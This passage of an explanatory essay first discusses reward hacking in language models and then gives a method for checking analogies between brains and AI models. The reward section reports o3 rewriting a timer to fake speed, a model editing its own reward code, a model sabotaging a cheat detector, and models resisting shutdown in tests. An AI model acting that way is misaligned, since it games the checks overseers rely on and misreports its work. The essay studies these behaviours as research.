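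Turner has also withdrawn one of his reasons. In 2022 he imagined a robot that learns from nothing and acquires other values long before it has any concept of reward. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that crave it, before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward may therefore be present from the start of reinforcement learning, which can then strengthen them. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still doesn't expect it to arise from ordinary training.

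### Models that cheat their graders

Models now often get high scores in ways their developers didn't intend, which is called reward hacking. This was predictable. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a stand-in for the true reward "unhackable" if raising the expected score on it can never lower the true one, and prove that stand-ins usually don't meet this condition. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy identify one common flaw, which is that reward functions mix what people want with what they believe will help them get it. If a robot earns points for buying coffee beans as well as for making coffee, it may buy far more beans than anyone needs.

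In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of research engineering tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a larger set of software tasks. The model could read the scoring program in the research tasks, which probably explains much of the difference. In one case METR asked it to make a program run faster, and it rewrote the timer so that every run looked fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user had intended, and all ten answers were no.

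So the model wasn't simply confused about the request. But METR was testing a finished model, so there was no reward to earn, and no score could change the model's parameters. Perhaps o3 mistook the test for training, or perhaps training had left it with a habit of raising scores, and the cheating would look the same in either case.

Turner argues that the term "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. A model may find an unintended way to satisfy the grader, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of calculating them. Or it may seek the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the number that records it. Nearly all the cheating researchers have seen is of the first kind. Rewriting a timer is an example, because it falsifies something the grader measures but doesn't change how the reward is calculated.

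In 2024, Anthropic researchers looked for a more extreme behaviour, a model tampering with its own reward. They trained a model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of gaming, then gave it access to a copy of its own reward code. It altered the code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. That is some evidence against a strong desire for reward, since the training was meant to bring it out. It is also evidence that a model can tamper with its reward without being trained to do that specifically.

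A later Anthropic experiment shows how little of a model's behavior the reward alone determines. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues described a model that was trained on text about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then on real tasks where the cheats worked. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. When asked to help build a detector for this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

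The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time and collected the same kind of reward, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. If reward simply became the model's goal, the instruction should have made little difference. The result fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever the model was doing, including how it interpreted its own behaviour. It does not suggest that a model without a craving for reward would be harmless.

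### Finding out what a model is after

Researchers can test for a goal by giving a model choices in which different goals lead to different actions. The table compares three goals a coding model might have.

| Situation | Wants the program to work | Wants to pass the tests | Wants the reward number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty test rejects a correct program | Keeps the program and reports the fault | Changes the program | Changes the program |
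| The model can raise its stored reward without changing the program or the test results | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Raises it |
| The tests will run, but the model knows that nobody will compute a reward | Writes a working program | Passes the tests | Has no reason to try |

The cheating that METR observed is like the situation in the top row, where a model that wants reward and one that wants to pass the tests do the same thing. In the other two situations, they would act differently. A single choice would prove little, because a model might pick an option by accident or because it resembled something in training. Turner has said that, to change his mind, a model would have to choose reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across many kinds of task, and try to influence the reward signal itself. It would also have to learn this from ordinary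 training, not from instructions to do so or examples of it.

A model's statements about its reasons are weaker evidence. If it writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, repeating text about AI from its training data, or treating reward as a means to something else. Researchers could check by intervening inside the model, as they did with the rhyming couplets. If suppressing a feature that represents the grader stops the cheating, the model was relying on that feature, but this wouldn't show that pleasing the grader was its final aim.

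Some models resist shutdown in tests, but that alone doesn't show whether a model values its own existence or only an unfinished task. If it is protecting the task, it should stop resisting once the task is complete or someone else has taken it over, whereas a model that values its existence should keep resisting.

The safeguards developers need depend on which of these goals a model has. If it aims to increase the reward number, they have to protect the computer that stores that number. If it aims to pass the tests, protecting that computer won't help, and they need tests that only a working program can pass.

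## How to check an analogy between a brain and a model

People keep making new comparisons between brains and AI models. Few readers can test these comparisons in a laboratory, but they can check whether the argument gives any reason to believe its conclusion. Philosophers and psychologists who study analogy have worked out much of what to look for.

### What a good analogy needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes two conditions that the philosopher Paul Bartha places on an argument by analogy. First, in the source (the thing we reason from), the shared features must be clearly connected to the further feature we want to infer. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target (the thing we reason about), with no known difference that would break it.

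Bartha gives an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge the guess, one has to know why the claim about rectangles is true. A rectangle's area is the product of its sides, *a* × *b*, and a fixed perimeter fixes their sum. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, and the same is true of three numbers. A box has faces with areas *ab*, *bc* and *ca*. A fixed surface area fixes their sum, and their product is the square of the volume, so the guess is right.

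Shared features don't support an analogy without such a connection. For both the colour of swans and the length of lines, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but this shared feature gives no reason to expect lines of one length to do so.

Mary Hesse wanted the connection between the shared properties and the predicted one to be causal, which is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path. Pointed metal attracts electricity, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one, only that they went together, and he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." AI researchers are in much the same position, since they often don't know what causes a model's abilities.

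The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a match between systems of relations, whether or not the things themselves are alike. "Brains and artificial networks both consist of many connected units" describes what they are made of. To judge whether a system can learn, it is far more useful to compare how the parts affect one another, as in "A wrong prediction changes the connections so that the next prediction is better." In Gentner's theory, relations that belong to a larger connected system count for more than isolated ones.

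An analogy can mislead even when the two things share many relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that there could be life on Mars. Mars today is also freezing, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does. But freezing makes life less likely, so the analogy better supports life on ancient Mars.

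In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) objected to people who expected a neural network to think because it was parallel and interconnected, like a brain. He pointed out that earthworms have neurons too. A computer chip can add because its designer understood addition well enough to show that the transistors would do it, not because its beads of solder resemble the beads of an abacus. In *Failure by Analogy*, he proposed testing such analogies by explaining to someone who has never seen a brain why the machine should work. The Wright brothers, for example, could have explained how a wing produces lift to someone who had never seen a bird.

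In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, the economist Robin Hanson disputes the distinction between surface and deep similarities. He compares a hammer with a mask that has a similar texture and colour. That similarity is superficial for judging how hard they are to carry, but it is what matters for judging how they would look on a wall. Hanson is right that whether a similarity is deep depends on the purpose, and Bartha's first condition allows for this because it ties the shared features to a particular conclusion.

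### Seven steps

These ideas lead to a procedure for checking a claim about a model that rests on a comparison with the brain.

1. Replace the borrowed word with the mechanism it names, on both sides. If the argument stops being convincing, it depended on the word.
2. Write out the mapping, listing which part of the brain corresponds to which part of the model. Look for parts without a partner, and for parts whose partner changes halfway through the argument.
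3. Find the property the conclusion depends on, and explain how it produces the result in the brain.
4. Ask whether the model shares that property, lacks it, or might have it for all anyone knows. (These are the positive, negative and neutral parts of the analogy.)
5. Try a rival mapping that fits the facts about as well. If it leads to a different conclusion, the original mapping proves little.
6. Look for a counterexample in biology, such as an animal that has the ability without the brain feature.
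7. Name a result that would prove the inference wrong. It could come from an ablation, like the ones that showed how little the Hierarchical Reasoning Model owed to its two modules, or from a prediction with a date.

The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general scheme can certify an analogy. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) describes his view that each inference gets its strength from a local fact about the two things compared. The steps are compatible with this view, since they help a reader find out which local facts to look up and don't produce a verdict by themselves.

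### Cells that respond to bars of light

The procedure should pass analogies that worked, because one that rejected every analogy would be useless. One of the most successful analogies is between the visual cortex and convolutional networks.

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats and found two main types, as Lindsay recounts in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020). A simple cell responds to a bar of light at a particular angle and place. A complex cell also prefers one angle, but responds just as strongly if the bar moves a little. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that each complex cell probably gets its input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different places.

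This explanation doesn't depend on anything specific to living cells. Suppose a row of six pixels is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright. A "simple" unit subtracts each pixel from the one to its right, which gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the edge. If the edge moves one place to the left, the result is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. A "complex" unit that takes the largest of the first three numbers gives 1 both times, so it detects the edge despite the small shift.

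Kunihiko Fukushima built a network from layers of such units, with each pair of layers feeding the next. In *Neocognitron* (1980), he reported that after training, each pattern he used activated a single unit in the last layer, wherever the pattern appeared in the image. The analogy meets both of Bartha's conditions because the arrangement of cells in the brain explains why shifting a pattern makes little difference, and the same arrangement works in a network for the same reason.

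In 1989, Yann LeCun ran what amounts to an ablation. He trained several small networks on 320 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 160 others. A network with one fully connected hidden layer got 87% right. Connecting each unit to only a small patch of the image raised this to 88.5%. Using the same weights at every position in one layer raised it to 94%, and in two layers to 98.4%. The last network had about a third as many weights as the fully connected one, so much of the improvement came from the borrowed structure.

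One part of the mapping doesn't match, because the brain has separate synapses at each position and can't share one set of weights across them. This difference doesn't affect the conclusion, which depends on having similar detectors in many places, not on how the system stores them.

The same analogy doesn't support other conclusions. Lindsay argues that because engineers built the parallels with the visual system into these networks, the parallels can't count as evidence that the networks see as animals do. That evidence has to come from similarities nobody designed. There are some, such as units in the first layer usually learning to respond to edges at particular angles. But noise and blur generally harm the networks' performance more than people's, and many networks rely too much on texture and too little on shape. In one set of tests based on human vision, the networks resembled people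 on roughly half. The analogy also rests on an incomplete account of the biology, since many cells in the first visual area of the cortex are neither simple nor complex, according to *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images in primary visual cortex*.

### Dopamine and the error in a prediction

Another successful analogy went from the machine to the brain. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, a method by which a program learns to predict future reward. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that cells in the brain that release dopamine, a chemical signal, fire in a way that matches one quantity in this method, the prediction error:

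*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward that has just arrived, and *V* is the amount of future reward the program predicts from a given situation. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If things turn out better than predicted, *δ* is positive, and if they turn out worse, it is negative. The program then corrects its prediction by a fraction *α* of the error:

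*V*(now) ← *V*(now) + *αδ*

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. Let *γ* be 1 and *α* be 0.5, and let the predicted reward be zero before the light and after the juice. On the first trial, the light's value is 0, so the error is 0 when the light comes on and 1 when the juice arrives. The program then raises the light's value to 0.5. On the second trial, the error is 0.5 when the light comes on, because the predicted reward rises from 0 to 0.5, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when the juice arrives.

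| Trial | Value of the light | Error at the light | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After many trials, no juice | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Schultz had seen this pattern in monkeys. At first, their dopamine cells fired a burst when juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a light signaled juice, the cells fired a burst at the light and not at the juice. If the juice didn't arrive, the cells fired less than usual at about the time it was due.

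Gentner's preference for connected relations helps explain why this analogy is so strong. A single subtraction in the formula predicts when the burst will move, when it will disappear and when firing will drop. Rival mappings predict the results less well. If dopamine signalled only pleasure, the juice would keep causing a burst. If it signalled any kind of surprise, the missing juice would cause a burst instead of a drop.

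In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the signal causes learning. Once rats have learned that a sound means sugar water, they learn little about a light that comes on with the sound, because the sugar is no surprise. When the researchers stimulated the rats' dopamine cells just as the sugar arrived, creating an artificial error signal, the rats did learn about the light.

The analogy has also led to new discoveries. Some AI systems learn the whole range of rewards that might follow, not only the average. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind predicted that dopamine cells would vary in a similar way, so that some would signal that a reward was worse than expected while others signalled that the same reward was better than expected. Recordings from mice supported the prediction. But dopamine cells also respond to things the simple formula leaves out, such as movement.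 The mapping also gives no reason to think that a program that calculates *δ* enjoys its rewards, because the formula contains no counterpart to enjoyment.

### What ten layers can do

Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, used a comparison with the brain to argue that deep networks would succeed. The argument in Sutskever, in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, an essay from January 2015, has these steps:

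- A biological neuron fires at most about 100 times a second.
- People can recognise a face or an object in about a tenth of a second.
- A neuron can fire only about ten times in that period, so the brain has time for about ten steps in a row.
- One layer of artificial neurons can do the work of one step in the brain.
- A large network with ten layers can therefore do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second.

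The argument depends most on the premise about what one layer can do, since the other premises concern only the brain. It is also the easiest premise to miss. *Overview* (Guerzhoy, 2016), a set of course slides based on Sutskever's, lists the facts about speed and the conclusion but omits this premise. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) criticises a later version of the argument for assuming that biological and artificial neurons are equivalent, and calls it "extraordinarily dubious".

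Sutskever had acknowledged in his essay that real neurons might be much more powerful than artificial ones, or much less, for example if they are so noisy that the brain needs many of them for one operation. His argument holds even if the two are somewhat unequal. Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate one cell of the cortex, millisecond by millisecond. If every step in the brain needed eight layers, ten steps would need 80, and by the end of 2015 researchers were recognising images with networks of 152 layers. The exact number of layers needed is doubtful, but the claim that a moderately deep network is enough for fast perception still stands.

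The premise about firing rates is slightly wrong. Each cell in a chain has to fire only once to pass a signal along, so the delay at each cell, rather than its firing rate, limits the number of steps. A common estimate for the visual system is about ten milliseconds per stage, which happens to give the same ten steps.

Sutskever acted on the argument before he published it. He told Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that it motivated his work with Alex Krizhevsky on a large vision network. That network, AlexNet, had eight layers and easily won a 2012 contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, which was a real success for the prediction. But the best vision networks of early 2015 had 20 to 25 layers, so ten was too low an estimate of how many layers engineers would find useful.

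The conclusion is also only that some setting of the weights would do the job. Sutskever treated whether training will find that setting as a separate question. The conclusion covers only what people do very quickly, which fits the biology because the brain's feedback loops have little time to operate in the first tenth of a second. Lindsay reports that earlier layered models of vision corresponded to roughly the first 100 to 150 milliseconds of visual processing. For slower tasks, the argument gives no reason to expect either success or failure.

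### Do models need sleep?

Someone might argue that AI models can't learn on the job because people store the day's learning during sleep and models don't sleep.

The first step is to replace the borrowed words. While an animal sleeps, cells in its hippocampus that were active during the day tend to fire again in a similar order. Many neuroscientists think this replay helps the cortex store lasting memories. For a model, "learning on the job" means doing better in later work because of what happened in earlier work. The conclusion is much less obvious once the claim is reworded: brains replay recent activity while they are offline and models don't, so nothing that happens to a model today can improve its work tomorrow.

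Next comes the mapping.

| In a person | In an AI agent |
|---|---|
| What happens during the day | Text in the context window |
| Lasting changes in synapses | Changes in the parameters |
| A notebook | Files that the agent saves and rereads |
| Sleep | Nothing during ordinary use |

The conclusion depends on lasting storage that later work can use. Unconsciousness, dreams and a nightly schedule matter only if that storage requires them.

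A model's parameters stay fixed in ordinary use, but an agent that saves notes has lasting storage, and rereading a note can work better than having trained on the same text. In the interview with Karpathy, Patel calculated that one version of Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of parameters per training token but holds 320 kilobytes per token in its context window, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared what a model keeps in its parameters to a hazy recollection. It is not known whether notes can replace practice for skills that are hard to put into words.

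Mapping sleep to training between sessions gives the opposite answer. Developers can save records of an agent's work and train the model on them before its next session. Under this mapping, models can sleep whenever their developers choose. It fits the function of sleep at least as well as the original mapping, so the claim that models don't sleep describes how companies run them, not a limit of the technology.

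There is also a counterexample in biology. In 2021 Nitin Chouhan and colleagues taught fruit flies to associate a smell with sugar. Flies that ate afterwards needed extra sleep to form a lasting memory, but flies that went hungry formed one without the extra sleep, using a different set of cells. In a more familiar example, people who learn a colleague's name in the morning can usually use it that afternoon, without sleeping in between.

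The last step is to name a result that would prove the claim wrong. Researchers produced two such results in January 2026. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used a model as its own teacher. The model could do a new task well when its context window included an example. They trained the same model to behave the same way without the example, which moved the skill from the context window into the parameters. One model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

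Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues went further and changed a model's parameters while it was working. They applied reinforcement learning to its attempts at a single hard problem, so that it learned from each round before starting the next. The model beat the best previous result on almost all the problems they tried, which included open questions in mathematics and writing fast code for graphics chips. However, they wanted one excellent solution to each problem rather than skills that would carry over to other work.

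So models can learn after deployment. These experiments don't show whether an agent can keep learning for months in an ordinary job, where nobody scores its attempts and much of what it sees is wrong or confidential. A company could test this by giving one of its agents a month of real tasks, then comparing it on new tasks with a copy that has the original parameters and no notes. If the two do equally well, the agent has learned nothing useful on the job. If the experienced agent does better, the company could find out where it stored what it learned by deleting only its notes or resetting only its parameters to their original values.

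### When the model lacks something

Like many arguments based on missing brain parts, the claim about sleep mistakenly treats a difference from the brain as proof that a model can't do something. A machine can sometimes do what an animal does by a different method, as aeroplanes do when they fly without flapping their wings.

Yudkowsky made this error in the same essay in which he warned against surface analogies. He wrote that expecting a neural network to think was like building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping it would walk. A reader later quoted the passage in a comment and added, "This has aged poorly." Yudkowsky was right that a vague likeness to the brain was no reason to expect a network to think. But a bad argument for a conclusion isn't evidence against it, and there were better arguments for neural networks, including their results on handwritten digits.

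He also wrote that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain, with no reference to the brain, how their algorithm would produce intelligence. Developers have since built models that complete a day's worth of professional programming, but they still can't explain in detail how the models do it. His test is good for checking whether an argument rests on more than resemblance, but failing it doesn't show that a system won't work. The seven steps therefore end with an experiment and don't require a full explanation.

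A difference from the brain can be an advantage. Lindsay notes that some deep networks outperform people on certain visual tasks. An engineer counts this as a success, but a neuroscientist who wants a model of human vision has to count it as a mismatch. A model may therefore score lower on resemblance to the brain partly because it performs better than people.

Some differences do limit what a model can do. The Transmitter gives the example of asking ChatGPT to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada. A brain's activity changes continuously and can keep track of time, but a transformer works in separate steps, and nothing in its calculation measures how long they take. This argument is sound because it identifies what the task requires and shows that the model lacks it. The Transmitter adds that ChatGPT can manage the delay by running a short program. The limit therefore applies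 to the transformer alone, and a test of what the whole product can do has to be run with its tools switched on.
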